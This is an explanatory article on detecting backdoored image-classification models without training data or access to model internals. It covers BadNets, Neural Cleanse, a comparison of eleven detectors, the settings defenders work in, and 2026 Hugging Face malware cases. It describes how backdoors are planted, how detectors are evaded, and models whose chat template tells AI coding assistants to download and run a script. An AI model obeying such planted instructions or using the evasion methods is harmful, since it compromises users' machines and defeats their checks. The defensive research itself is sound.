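# Detecting backdoored models without training data or access to model internals

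## Backdoors and the detector's task

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model and that appears only when an input contains the attacker's chosen signal, the trigger. Some papers call the backdoor a trojan. The model works normally on all other inputs, so its owner has no obvious reason to suspect it. Training a large neural network takes a lot of computing power, so many users either pay someone else to do it or download a finished network and adapt it. In both cases, a stranger has controlled the weights, the numbers inside the network that determine what it does, and could have planted a backdoor.

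Much later work starts from an example in *BadNets*, by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017). They trained a model to classify US road signs as stop signs, speed limits or warnings. Before training, they pasted a yellow square, roughly the size of a Post-it note, onto pictures of stop signs and relabelled those pictures as speed limits. The model averaged 89.3% accuracy on ordinary signs, against 90.0% for one trained on unaltered data, and it classified 90.3% of the stop signs with a yellow square as speed limits. They also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note stuck to it, and the model labelled it a speed limit with 95% confidence.

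Ordinary testing does not catch the backdoor. Gu and colleagues assume a fairly careful user, who measures the model's accuracy on pictures kept out of training and rejects the model if it scores too low. But those pictures carry no trigger, so they do not activate the backdoor. In a simpler experiment with handwritten digits, the error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and in some versions of the attack it fell slightly.

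### The patch formula

A computer stores an image as a grid of numbers, one or more for each pixel. For a patch like the yellow square, a short formula describes how the trigger enters the image:

x′ = (1 − m)x + mp

Here x is the original image and x′ is the image with the trigger. The pattern p holds the trigger's colours, and the mask m has one value for every pixel position and determines where the pattern goes. The multiplication is pixel by pixel, so the pattern replaces the original pixel where m is 1 and leaves it unchanged where m is 0. For a white 4 × 4 square on a 32 × 32 image, m is 1 at 16 positions and 0 at the other 1,008.

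Blending ratios between 0 and 1 give a faint overlay. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) describes an attack on face recognition whose trigger is a pair of black-framed glasses. At a blending ratio of 0.2, each affected pixel keeps 80% of its original value. Other triggers do not fit the blending formula. For example, one attack bends the image very slightly, which moves pixels without adding any pattern.

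To plant the backdoor, the attacker usually adds the trigger to a small share of the training images, changes their labels to the target class (the class the attacker wants the model to assign to triggered inputs) and trains the model as usual. The glasses attack worked more than 90% of the time after its designers poisoned only about one training image in 10,000. Attackers can also skip training and edit the model's weights directly. In *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) cite an attack that does this without any data in less than a tenth of a second.

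A successful attacker keeps two measures high. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target class.

Backdoors are easy to confuse with adversarial examples, which are small changes to an input, typically tailored to one image, that make an unmodified model fail. To create a backdoor, an attacker must first tamper with the model so that the same trigger works on many different images.

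### Four tasks for a defender

A defender can intervene at several points. Someone who holds the training data can look for poisoned examples and remove them before training. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, which examines the features a network computes for each training image. Poisoned images often differ from clean ones along one direction in those features. Filtering the data does not help someone who has only downloaded the model, and it cannot catch a backdoor that an attacker added by editing the weights.

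Someone who has only the finished model can check whether it contains a backdoor before using it. This task, called post-training detection, is the main subject here.

Once a model is running, a defender can screen each input. STRIP, a well-known method, perturbs an image in many ways and compares the model's predictions. The predictions vary for a normal image but tend to stay the same for one that contains a trigger. Screening slows the system down and can raise false alarms on unusual but clean inputs.

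Finally, a defender can try to remove a backdoor, for instance by deleting suspicious neurons or training the model a little further. Removal often follows inspection, though some defenders clean every model they receive without first checking it for a backdoor.

Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 published defences and found that nearly 60%, including both detection and removal methods, work after training. They call defending at this stage a worst case because the attack has already succeeded.

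### The parts of a model and the scores of a detector

A model's architecture is the number and type of its layers and how they connect. A clean model and a backdoored copy of it usually share an architecture and differ only in their weights.

Most image classifiers have two parts. The backbone, made up of the earlier layers, turns an image into a list of numbers called features. The head, made up of the final layer or layers, turns those features into one raw score, or logit, per class. The class with the highest logit is the model's answer. In the simplest kind of head, the logit for class i is wᵢ·h + bᵢ, where h is the list of features, wᵢ is a list of weights for that class and bᵢ is a constant. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities.

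A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each adjustable number, that show how steeply a result rises or falls as that number changes slightly. Training uses gradients to adjust the model's weights. A defender can instead keep the weights fixed and use gradients to adjust the input, but the standard way to compute them works backwards through the model's layers, which requires access to its internals.

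A detector typically gives each model a suspicion score and flags the model if its score passes a threshold chosen by the defender. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of backdoored models that the detector flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean models that it flags. If a detector flags 45 of 50 backdoored models and 5 of 50 clean ones, its TPR is 90% and its FPR is 10%. Neither figure means much alone, since a detector that flags every model has a TPR of 100%. Papers on input screening report the same two rates for images instead of models.

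Lowering the threshold can never reduce either rate. To compare detectors without picking a threshold, researchers report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 means every backdoored model scores higher than every clean one. A user still has to pick a threshold, and a detector with a high AUC can do badly at that threshold.

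### Neural Cleanse

In 2019, Wang, Yao and colleagues presented *Neural Cleanse*, which they believed was the first general system for detecting backdoors and repairing affected models. It assumes that the defender has the whole model, a set of correctly labelled clean images and the hardware to run a long search.

A backdoor creates a shortcut to its target class. If a patch of 16 pixels sends any image to that class, then the smallest change that sends every image there can be no larger than 16 pixels. Turning every cat, truck and frog into a horse should take a much bigger change if nobody has planted a trigger for "horse". So the defender finds the smallest universal trigger for each class and checks whether any of them is suspiciously small.

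The search begins by treating one class, t, as the suspected target. The defender applies a candidate mask m and pattern p to the clean images, using the patch formula above, and adjusts both to minimise

loss(t, f(x′)) + λ|m|

In the first term, f(x′) is the model's prediction for the altered image, and the loss is large when that prediction is far from t. The second term is the size of the trigger, measured by the mask's L1 norm, which is the sum of its values. The number λ sets how heavily the search penalizes size. If λ is too low, the search returns a large trigger, and if it is too high, the trigger becomes too small to work. Wang and colleagues adjust λ during the search so that the trigger still moves more than 99% of the clean images into class t. They also let mask values range between 0 and 1, because gradients cannot be used to optimize a mask whose values can only be 0 or 1.

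The defender then repeats the search for every class. A ten-class model yields ten triggers, and the defender uses a statistical test to check whether one of them is abnormally small.

Wang and colleagues answer it with the median absolute deviation, or MAD. The table works through the test on ten invented sizes.

| Class | Trigger size (invented) | Distance from the median | Anomaly index |
|---|---|---|---|
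| 0 | 71 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 84 | 14 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 57 | 13 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 98 | 28 | 1.40 |
| 4 | 63 | 7 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 12 | 58 | 2.90 |
| 6 | 90 | 20 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 48 | 22 | 1.10 |
| 8 | 69 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 9 | 78 | 8 | 0.40 |

In order, the sizes are 12, 48, 57, 63, 69, 71, 78, 84, 90, 98. The median is 70, halfway between the two middle values, 69 and 71. The third column gives each size's distance from 70. In order, the distances are 1, 1, 7, 8, 13, 14, 20, 22, 28, 58, and their median, 13.5, is the MAD. Multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 gives about 20.0 and makes it comparable to a standard deviation when the values follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve. Dividing each distance by 20.0 gives the anomaly index.

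The defender flags any class whose index exceeds 2 and whose trigger is smaller than the median. Class 5 has an index of 2.9, so the defender concludes that the model has a backdoor targeting class 5. The defender ignores unusually large triggers because they only mean that a class is hard to reach. The method uses medians because one extreme value barely changes them.

The test can miss a backdoor. In the same example, if the smallest trigger had size 35 instead of 12, the median and the MAD would not change, but the index for class 5 would drop to 1.75 and the model would pass.

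Wang and colleagues tested the method on six backdoored models that classified handwritten digits, traffic signs or faces, and on their clean counterparts. Every backdoored model had an index above 3, and every clean one had an index below 2. The recovered triggers were often close to the real ones. For the digit model, the search found a trigger of size 12 in the same corner of the image where the attacker had used 16 pixels. In two face models that other researchers had backdoored with a different technique, the recovered trigger was far smaller than the original and in a different place. The search finds any small pattern that sets off the backdoor, not necessarily the one the attacker used.

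Naming the target class was harder. In a face model with 1,283 classes, the method flagged the right class along with 23 wrong ones. Some wrong flags are expected by chance, since about 2.3% of values in a normal distribution lie more than two standard deviations below the mean, or roughly 29 of 1,283 classes. The clean version of that model produced no flags, so the sizes cannot have followed a normal distribution closely, but having more classes still makes chance flags more likely.

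Wang and colleagues also looked for ways to defeat their own method. On the traffic-sign model, the test failed when the white square was larger than 14 × 14 pixels, about a fifth of the image, because the recovered trigger was as large as those for classes without a backdoor. It also worked less well when an attacker planted separate backdoors for more than 8 of the 43 classes, since small triggers were no longer unusual. A backdoor that works only on images from one class forces the defender to search every pair of classes. Later attackers built triggers that change from image to image, which Abbasi and colleagues list among the cases where this kind of search can fail. Six backdoored models are also a small sample. When Abad and colleagues ran a range of defences through more than 3,000 experiments, the results varied substantially with the set-up.

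Neural Cleanse needed four things from the defender, and later detectors try to do without one or more of them:

- Clean images. The main experiments used the training set, though half of the test set worked about as well.
- Gradients, and so access to the model's weights.
- A fixed list of classes to search one at a time. The 1,283-class face model took 5.2 hours on one graphics card, or 1.3 hours with a shortcut that dropped unpromising classes early. For larger models the full search could take up to 17 days.
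- A threshold. The value of 2 comes from a statistical convention about normal curves, not from measurements on a large collection of clean and backdoored models.

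## What "data-free" and "model-free" mean

Researchers sometimes describe the same detector differently. In *DeBackdoor*, Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues (2025) allow the defender a small set of clean images and fault Neural Cleanse only for needing the model's internals. Yu and colleagues allow no images, so they count Neural Cleanse among the methods that need data. It is fairer to compare detectors on two scales: how much data the defender has and how much of the model the defender can see.

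### From the training set to no inputs

A defender who holds the training set has the most information, but most post-training detectors don't require it. *MM-BD* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2022) notes that these detectors typically assume the defender has independently collected a small set of clean samples from every class.

Substitute samples are real inputs that resemble the training data but come from a different source. For example, someone inspecting a face-recognition model may not have access to the private photographs it was trained on but can download public photographs of other people.

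Synthetic inputs come next. The simplest kind is noise, an image whose pixels all have random values. A defender can also train a generator, a network that turns random numbers into images. *DHBE* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses one to remove backdoors. It trains a new model to imitate the backdoored one on the generator's images, while the generator learns to produce images on which the two models disagree. A separate penalty discourages the new model from reacting strongly to small patterns, so it should have the original's accuracy without its backdoor. The procedure uses no real images, and Yan and colleagues call it data-free.

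Some defenders use no inputs. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents DFBScanner, which reads the weights of a model's final layer without running the model.

"Data-free" refers to the far end of this scale. In their paper on HTell, a detector that feeds noise to a model's head, Yu and colleagues define it to mean that the defender has none of the model's training or test samples and no substitutes that resemble them. This definition rules out public photographs but allows noise.

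The boundary is less clear for realistic synthetic images. Model inversion, for example, uses a model's gradients to construct images that the model strongly associates with a class. Wang and colleagues mention detectors that search for triggers on such images instead of real ones. On a strict reading of the definition, these images are substitutes for the training data, but on a looser reading they are acceptable because the defender started with only the model.

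### From weights to a bare label

At the open end of the second scale, the defender has the weights and can compute gradients with them. A defender with less access may still see activations, the numbers that the layers produce for a given input, including the features that pass from the backbone to the head. Many defenders see only the final output, which may be a probability for each class (sometimes called a soft label) or just the name of the winning class (a hard label).

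Hard labels make it difficult to search for a trigger. Suppose a candidate trigger raises the probability of "horse" from 5% to 30% while "truck" stays on top. A defender can tell that the candidate is promising only if the model returns probabilities, because the label hasn't changed. *Model X-ray* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) still detects backdoors from labels alone. It has the model label the image at each point of a grid on a plane through three clean images, then checks how much of the resulting map each class occupies.

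Someone inspecting a paid or restricted service may also face a limit on the number of queries. A grid of 100 by 100 points takes 10,000 queries for one plane, and Su and colleagues use several planes. Other detectors need few queries because they send the same short list of inputs to every model. A provider can impose a query limit whether the service returns probabilities or labels, so it is a separate restriction.

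A defender can know a model's architecture, such as ResNet-18, a widely used image network, without seeing any of its weights. Some detectors, including HTell, need that knowledge. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ARCGEN*, define black-box methods as those that do not rely on a model's architecture, parameters or gradients. Popovic and colleagues give universal litmus patterns (ULP), a method that sends specially learned images to a model, only partial credit for black-box access because ULP needs the architecture and training settings.

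### Two uses of "model-free"

A model-free detector uses only a model's outputs, not its weights, gradients or activations. Most researchers call this "black-box". "Model-free" is less common and can also mean something quite different.

When discussing how to choose a detector's settings, Yu and colleagues contrast detectors that keep fixed settings with detectors that rely on a collection of trained models. They mention "model-free" as one constraint a defender might face. The term there seems to mean that the defender has no shadow models, which are clean and backdoored models that a defender trains to teach or calibrate a detector. Popovic and colleagues more clearly call this condition "single-instance", because the developer has one copy of one model and cannot train others to compare it with.

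A detector can be model-free in one sense and not in the other. MM-BD looks for inputs that give one class an unusually large lead over the others, which requires gradients but no shadow models. Yang and colleagues' ArcGen learns a set of queries and reads only the model's output probabilities, but it needs hundreds of shadow models.

### What a detector needs beforehand

Inspecting a model can require much less than developing the detector did. HTell inspects a model without any data, but Yu and colleagues first trained 85 clean and 485 backdoored models to choose the type of noise, the statistic and the threshold for each architecture. DFBScanner does not run the model it inspects, yet its designers configured it with 160 clean and 864 backdoored models from the same four datasets as the models they later tested.

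Training those models takes training data. A defender with no images for a task cannot repeat the calibration for it, even though the inspection itself is data-free. The defender could calibrate on a different dataset and hope the settings carry over, but would be in a much weaker position than the defender in these experiments.

Most of ArcGen's requirements apply before the inspection. During the inspection, the defender sends the learned queries and reads the class probabilities, without needing to know the architecture. But Yang and colleagues assume that the defender knows the distribution of the training data, meaning what kinds of images it contains and in what proportions. In their experiments, they randomly split each training set, giving 55% to the attacker and 45% to the defender. They say the defender needs that much because models trained on too little data may behave unpredictably.

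On three of the four datasets, the defender then trains 256 clean and 256 backdoored models for each of three architectures, or 1,536 models per dataset. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the total is 384. The random split also makes the defender's images resemble the attacker's about as closely as possible. A defender who downloads a model trained on a private collection is unlikely to have images that similar to the training data.

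A website that hosts thousands of models of a few familiar types can train HTell's 570 calibration models once and reuse the settings, but training that many makes little sense for someone who wants to check a single downloaded model.

Yu and colleagues also tested whether HTell could work without a trusted threshold. They considered a defender who has a mix of clean and backdoored models but does not know which are which, and ranked the models by suspicion. They scored each ranking by average precision, which reaches 100% when every backdoored model ranks above every clean one. With 10 backdoored and 100 clean models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the scores ranged from 91.45% to 100% across four architectures. Such a ranking helps a defender decide which models to examine first, but it does not provide a cutoff for calling a model backdoored, and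 it requires more than one model.

MM-BD uses no calibration models. Wang and colleagues assume that no clean classifier exists for the same task, partly because a defender who had one could use it instead of the suspect model. MM-BD compares a model's most extreme class with its other classes, and flags the model if a result that extreme would have less than a 5% chance of occurring without a backdoor. Wang and colleagues used this conventional 5% threshold in all their experiments. However, when Yu and colleagues compared DFBScanner with earlier detectors, they found that the fixed thresholds of MM-BD and Neural Cleanse were no longer the best choice when the architecture or dataset changed, so they retuned both for each combination.

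Open settings are difficult because the inspected model may pair any architecture with any dataset, and the defender cannot fix the pairing in advance. Even large experiments cover only part of this range. HTell's main benchmark includes 20 of the 48 possible pairings of its 12 architectures and 4 datasets. Yu and colleagues also calibrated HTell for each architecture beforehand, which a defender in an open setting could not do. They acknowledge that calibration can be hard for new architectures and that detection in open settings remains unsolved.

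### Cases that are hard to classify

HTell is data-free during inspection, but it is not fully model-free because it needs access to activations. Yu and colleagues assume that the defender cannot see the head's weights or gradients and can only send it feature values and read the resulting logits. An ordinary online service doesn't allow this, because it accepts images and returns predictions, with no way to send features straight to the head. The defender must also pass a batch of 32 noise images through the backbone and read the activations to find the range of values the head normally receives.

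Yang and colleagues call MM-BD a black-box method, while Su and colleagues list it among the methods that need a model's parameters and gradients. In the original procedure, Wang and colleagues start from 30 random images for each class and use gradients to change each image step by step, maximizing the gap between that class's logit and the highest logit of any other class. Computing these gradients requires the weights, so Su and colleagues are right about the method as published.

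The confusion is understandable, because the quantity that MM-BD maximises depends only on the outputs. A defender does not even need the logits to measure it. If z and p are the logits and probabilities of classes c and k, then

z_c − z_k = log(p_c / p_k)

because softmax divides both classes by the same total. As long as the service does not round its probabilities too coarsely, they reveal the lead of one class over another exactly. In principle, a defender could then estimate the gradient by nudging each number in the image and watching the lead change. A 32 × 32 colour image contains 3,072 numbers, so one estimate would take 3,073 queries, and every search needs many estimates. This version of MM-BD would be model-free, but it would cost an enormous number of queries, and it is not the version that Wang and colleagues tested.

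There is a similar disagreement about whether ULP needs data. Yu and colleagues describe it as a way to check a network without access to any data, but in the comparison by Popovic and colleagues it does not meet even the milder condition of needing only a few clean samples. The two accounts are compatible if inspection is considered separately from preparation. During inspection, the defender sends the suspect model learned patterns instead of photographs. Learning those patterns beforehand requires a collection of clean and backdoored models, and training those models requires data.

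Face recognition raises a different problem because the models do not output classes. Most image classifiers do closed-set classification, in which the model chooses from a fixed list of classes learned during training. Face-recognition systems usually have to handle people who were not in their training data, so they do open-set classification. The model turns each photograph into a feature vector, a list of numbers, and the system decides that two photographs show the same person if their vectors are close enough. Open-set classification is unrelated to an open setting, in which the defender does not know what kind of model they will receive.

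Unnervik, Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues (2024), in *Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection*, compare the feature vectors that two face models produce for the same photograph. They say their method works with black-box access and without any training data. A face model outputs its feature vector, whereas reading the features of an ordinary classifier would require access to its internals. "Black-box" is therefore accurate as long as the service returns the vector. The method would not work on a border gate that reports only "match" or "no match".

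The method needs substitute data. Two models arrange their features differently, so Unnervik and colleagues fit a translator between them, using part of a public collection of about 70,000 unlabelled face photographs. They chose this collection because neither model had trained on it. The method therefore does not need the models' training data, but it is not data-free as Yu and colleagues define the term. It also checks photographs one at a time while the system is in use, so it screens inputs rather than testing the model before deployment.

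### Eleven methods on both scales

The entries for two gradient-based detectors, FreeEagle and BARBIE, follow the descriptions by Yu and colleagues. The entry for MNTD, an earlier detector that also learns its queries, follows Yang and colleagues.

| Method | Data during inspection | Model access during inspection | Needed beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Clean images | Weights and gradients | No models; fixed threshold of 2 |
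| MM-BD | Noise | Weights and gradients | No models; fixed threshold of 5% |
| FreeEagle | Synthetic inputs to the later layers | Gradients through the later layers | More trained models than HTell |
| BARBIE | Noise | Gradients through the later layers | More trained models than HTell |
| DFBScanner | No inputs | Final-layer weights | 160 clean and 864 backdoored models |
| HTell | Noise | Activations and the head's logits | 85 clean and 485 backdoored models |
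| MNTD | Learned queries | Class probabilities | Shadow models; knowledge of the training distribution |
| ArcGen | Learned queries | Class probabilities | 384 to 1,536 shadow models per dataset; 45% of the training set |
| DeBackdoor | A few clean images | Class scores | No models; a list of general trigger types |
| Model X-ray | Clean images covering all classes | Predicted labels | No models assumed |
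| Face-model pairs | The photographs under inspection | Feature vectors, which are the output | A second model; public face photographs |

### Whether one constraint comes at the expense of the other

In the table, detectors that need less data tend to need more access to the model. MM-BD, FreeEagle, BARBIE, DFBScanner and HTell inspect models without real images, but all five use model internals. MNTD, ArcGen, DeBackdoor and Model X-ray use only the model's outputs, and all four need real data, either during inspection or to train shadow models. DHBE fits the pattern too, although it removes backdoors instead of detecting them. It needs no real images, but the defender trains its generator with gradients that pass through the backdoored model.

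A plausible reason is that clean images show how a model behaves in ordinary use, which gives the defender a starting point for finding unusual behaviour. Without them, the defender has to start searching from noise, and almost every change to the noise reveals nothing useful. Gradients show which changes to make, and access to the weights lets the defender skip the search. A defender with neither gradients nor clean images needs some other source of information about what a backdoor looks like.

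Comparing detectors only by the data and model access they need leaves out the work done beforehand, which often includes preparing a collection of shadow models. HTell and MM-BD both use noise. HTell doesn't need weights or gradients, but it needs 570 models for calibration, while MM-BD needs none. ArcGen uses no clean images during inspection, whereas DeBackdoor uses a few, but ArcGen needs a large share of the training set beforehand. With enough work in advance, a detector can need less data without needing more access, or less access without needing more data.

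The pattern has exceptions, and eleven methods are too few to establish a general rule. Neural Cleanse needs both clean images and full access to the model. Model X-ray has access to less of a model's output than DeBackdoor does, and both need only a small set of clean images.

MNTD and ArcGen satisfy both constraints if the constraints apply only during inspection, when the defender sends the suspect model queries that are not real images and reads only the probabilities it returns. None of the eleven satisfies both if the constraints also cover preparation, since MNTD and ArcGen need shadow models trained on similar data.

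MM-BD and DeBackdoor come closest to being both data-free and model-free. Neither needs shadow models. MM-BD needs gradients but no data, and DeBackdoor needs a few clean images but no gradients. Popovic and colleagues place two earlier detectors, B3D and AEVA, in the same setting as DeBackdoor, and note that both focus on patches that send every input to one target class.

Simply replacing DeBackdoor's clean images with noise could make its results unreliable. DeBackdoor tries many candidate triggers, looking for one that makes the model assign nearly all the test images to a single class. A clean model may assign most noise images to one class even without a trigger, so a high success rate on noise would be weak evidence of a backdoor.

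## Why defenders accept these constraints

How much a defender can see depends on how they access the model. A developer who downloads a model faces different limits than a customer who uses one online or an auditor who checks a whole repository.

### The developer

Many developers download models that companies and individuals publish on sites such as Hugging Face. These developers have full access to the model but usually lack its training data. *BARBIE*, by Zhang, Bai and colleagues, presents a detector for developers in this position.

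Suppliers have several reasons not to share training data. Yan and colleagues cite face recognition and medical imaging, where privacy concerns and the cost of collecting images make datasets unavailable. In federated learning, many participants train one model together while each keeps its own data, so nobody holds the full training set.

The person who uploaded a model may not have its training data either. In its spring report, Hugging Face (2026) found that independent developers' share of downloads rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025. Many of these developers compress, adapt and redistribute models that others trained, and someone can compress a model without seeing its training data.

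This lack of data influenced the focus of TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on backdoors that began in 2020. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), explains that the programme concentrated on finished models because organizations often get them from vendors or public repositories and know little or nothing about how the supplier trained them.

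### The customer

A customer who uses a model through an online service has neither the training data nor the weights. Providers withhold the weights because they are valuable intellectual property. With them, customers could run the model without paying and competitors could copy it. Reese and colleagues list several people accused of stealing AI code or trade secrets from companies including Tesla and Google. Popovic and colleagues note that a supplier can also impose these limits without an online service, by shipping the model as a program that the developer can run but not inspect.

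Even an honest provider can serve a backdoored model. Researchers at the security company Wiz found weaknesses in the AI platforms of SAP and Hugging Face that let them reach other customers' private material, including models on Hugging Face. Reese and colleagues warn that an attacker could use such weaknesses to alter a model. They also mention a ByteDance intern who allegedly sabotaged the company's model training. The provider can also replace the model at any time, so a customer who inspects it today can't be sure the same model will answer tomorrow.

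### The auditor

An auditor of a public repository can download every model's weights but lacks time and suitable data for each model. In November 2026, *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reported a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. These models do many jobs, including writing text, translating and generating images, and their training sets are just as varied. The auditor therefore works in an open setting, with no single task or type of training data to assume.

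### Malicious code and learned backdoors

Attackers already use model repositories, but the recent documented cases involve malicious code instead of learned backdoors. Malicious code is ordinary software that is packaged with a model and attacks the user's computer, whereas a learned backdoor is in the model's weights and changes only its outputs.

In May 2026, someone copied the description of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model and published a fake version on Hugging Face. According to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026), users who followed the instructions ran a script that installed software for stealing passwords and cryptocurrency on Windows computers. The repository showed about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours, though the attackers probably inflated that number. Investigators found six more repositories with a similar script.

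ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes another fake, a supposed language model that appeared on 24 November. Instead of weights, its files contained a program for stealing login details, so a backdoor detector would have had no model to inspect.

Düzgün's scan found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads in total. In two of them, the attacker had hidden a program for controlling the victim's computer at the end of the model file, after the weights. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that an update on 26 November made these models begin every reply with a command that unpacks and runs the program. People who downloaded them earlier had the program but not the command to start it, so there may be fewer infected computers than downloads.

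The other three models look more like backdoored ones. When a user types "What is", the models instruct AI coding assistants to download and run a script. The phrase works like a trigger, but the attacker put the instruction in the chat template, a short script in the model file that formats each prompt before the model receives it. The weights could be clean. A detector that examines only the weights would miss the attack, but a person could find it by reading the template.

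There is much less evidence of learned backdoors outside the laboratory. Reese and colleagues write that hidden triggers are "not currently being seen in the wild". When the programme's researchers ran their detectors on models from public repositories, they found no coordinated attacks on widely deployed systems. These findings are only mildly reassuring, because some of the detectors work poorly on large models and a good backdoor gives its victims little reason to report it. The case for looking for learned backdoors rests mainly on laboratory demonstrations. Still, the 2026 incidents show that attackers can get people to download a harmful model from a stranger, which is also how a learned backdoor would spread.

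### The argument for needing less

The argument for detecting backdoors without training data or access to model internals is that suppliers rarely release the data and sometimes withhold the internals. It also rests on the premise that methods needing less information can be used on more models.

"Rarely" may be too strong for training data. *Balancing Transparency and Risk* (Hintersdorf, Struppek and Kersting, 2023) says only that developers of open models do not always reveal exactly which data they used. More importantly, a defender without the training set can still have other data. Popovic and colleagues assume that a developer can obtain a small set of clean samples, which is reasonable for someone about to use a model. For example, a company that wants a model to recognize road signs needs photographs of road signs to check that it works. Public data is also plentiful. Hugging Face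 hosted about a million public datasets by August 2026, according to the technology research firm theCUBE Research.

Yan and colleagues ask why a defender who can collect enough clean data would not train a new model instead. This is a fair objection to methods for removing backdoors, which can need a lot of data. One such method lowered a model's accuracy by about 5% when the defender had 4% of the clean data, and by nearly twice as much when the defender had 1%. The objection is weaker for detection, because DeBackdoor needs only a small batch of images, far too few to train a new model.

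The auditor has a better reason to go without data. To find ten suitable samples for each of 3.27 million models, the auditor would have to work out what every model does and then collect more than 30 million inputs.

Only the customer, or a developer who receives a sealed program, has to work without the internals. The auditor and the developer who downloads open weights can both inspect the internals, but they may still choose a detector that doesn't use them. That can be sensible because a detector that uses only outputs does not have to handle every type of layer separately.

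Detection can fail even with access to a model's internals. In TrojAI's tests, methods that looked for statistical anomalies in the weights were fast and did best on small models, but were much less effective on large ones. Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach, although it takes much more computation. It reconstructs the trigger, as Neural Cleanse does, and usually relies on gradients, so its success is a reason to use the internals when they are available.

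A detector that runs on more models can still catch fewer backdoors. Suppose a collection contains 100 backdoored models and the defender can get the weights of 80. A detector that needs weights and catches 90% of the backdoored models it inspects will find 72. One that needs only outputs and catches 60% can inspect all 100 but will find only 60. Using the first detector on the 80 models with weights and the second on the other 20 would find 84. This hypothetical example illustrates why a defender should not limit every inspection to the access available in the worst case.

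A detector may also run on a model but fail to detect its backdoors. The TrojAI teams found that techniques that worked on images often failed on language, and adapting them took significant work.

A detector that needs less data can still be more accurate. Zhang and colleagues tested BARBIE, which uses no data during inspection, on more than 10,000 models. On average, it detected more backdoored models and raised fewer false alarms than the seven detectors they compared it with, some of which use clean data. But BARBIE's designers ran this test themselves, and the detector needs other trained models before inspection.

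### Data from a possible attacker

Popovic and colleagues study a scenario in which an attacker sends a developer a backdoored model and a few samples for checking it. They assume these samples are clean, but a cautious developer might not trust them. A detector that needs no samples avoids this problem.

An attacker who supplies the samples could mislead a detector without putting a trigger in any of them. Suppose the backdoor makes the model classify stop signs as speed limits but has no effect on other signs. If the attacker supplies no pictures of stop signs, a detector that tests candidate triggers on the supplied images could try the right trigger and see no effect. The samples could also be poisoned. Yan and colleagues point out that some triggers are invisible, which makes it hard to confirm that a dataset is clean, and that a defender cannot use poisoned data to remove a backdoor.

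These are reasons to distrust the supplier's data, but the developer can still collect their own, for example by photographing road signs. Zhang and colleagues make a similar distinction when they compare detectors. They record whether each one needs clean data and, separately, whether it needs any data, model or information from the attacker. By their account, Neural Cleanse needs clean data but nothing from the attacker, while FreeEagle needs no data but does need something from the attacker. A data-free detector can therefore require more trust than one that uses data.

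A defender who refuses the supplier's samples still has to test the supplier's model. An attacker who controls the training and knows how a detector works can try to train a backdoored model that passes it.

### Scanning at scale

A slow detector may be of little use to an auditor, however accurate it is. theCUBE Research reports that the number of public model repositories grew from 2.43 million to 2.96 million between January and August 2026, or roughly 2,500 a day. If every search took 5.2 hours, as Neural Cleanse's did on one face model, an auditor would need more than 500 graphics cards running all day to keep up with new models. At that rate, one card would need about 1,900 years to check the 3.27 million models that Düzgün scanned. Most of these models are not image classifiers, so this only illustrates the scale. A check that took one second per model would finish the same set in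 38 days, not counting download time.

Hugging Face found that interest in an open model tends to peak almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average, so a slow inspection could finish after most users already have the model. Auditors also have to scan updates, because the attacker behind two of the models that Düzgün found changed them after publication.

The auditor can save time by starting with popular models. According to theCUBE Research, 1.5% of repositories account for 99.2% of downloads. That is about 44,000 repositories, and at 5.2 hours per search, 100 graphics cards could search them all in a little over three months. This would protect most users, but not a company that an attacker has targeted with an obscure model made for that company's needs.

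Another option is to scan every model quickly and examine only the suspicious ones in depth. The quick scan still has to be accurate. A 1% false positive rate would flag about 33,000 clean models for in-depth examination, and any backdoored model the scan missed would not be examined further.

The need for speed is a stronger reason to detect backdoors without data than to detect them without access to model internals. An auditor who needs no data doesn't have to find samples for every model, and reading a model's weights can be faster than running it. Working without the weights doesn't save time in the same way, because estimating gradients from outputs alone can take thousands of queries.

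## Detectors that read the model but need no data

A defender who has a model's weights but no images must decide in advance what a backdoor would look like inside the model. Some data-free detectors check for an unusual row of weights in the last layer, for example, and others check whether one class is unusually easy to reach from random noise. Each detector can catch only backdoors that leave the trace it measures, so it misses any backdoor built to avoid that trace.

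### Why a backdoor changes the last layer

The fastest of these detectors concentrate on the last layer, which is small and computes the logit of each class i from the features h:

z_i = w_i·h + b_i

The row w_i holds the class's weights, and b_i is the class's bias. The dot means the model multiplies each feature by its weight and adds the results.

Suppose a trigger changes an image's features from h to h + δ. For the attack to work, the logit of the target class t must beat that of every other class j by some margin Δ:

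(w_t − w_j)·h + (w_t − w_j)·δ + (b_t − b_j) > Δ

The first term comes from the ordinary content of the image. If the image shows a truck and the attacker's target is "horse", this term normally favours "truck". The other two terms, which come from the trigger and the biases, have to outweigh it.

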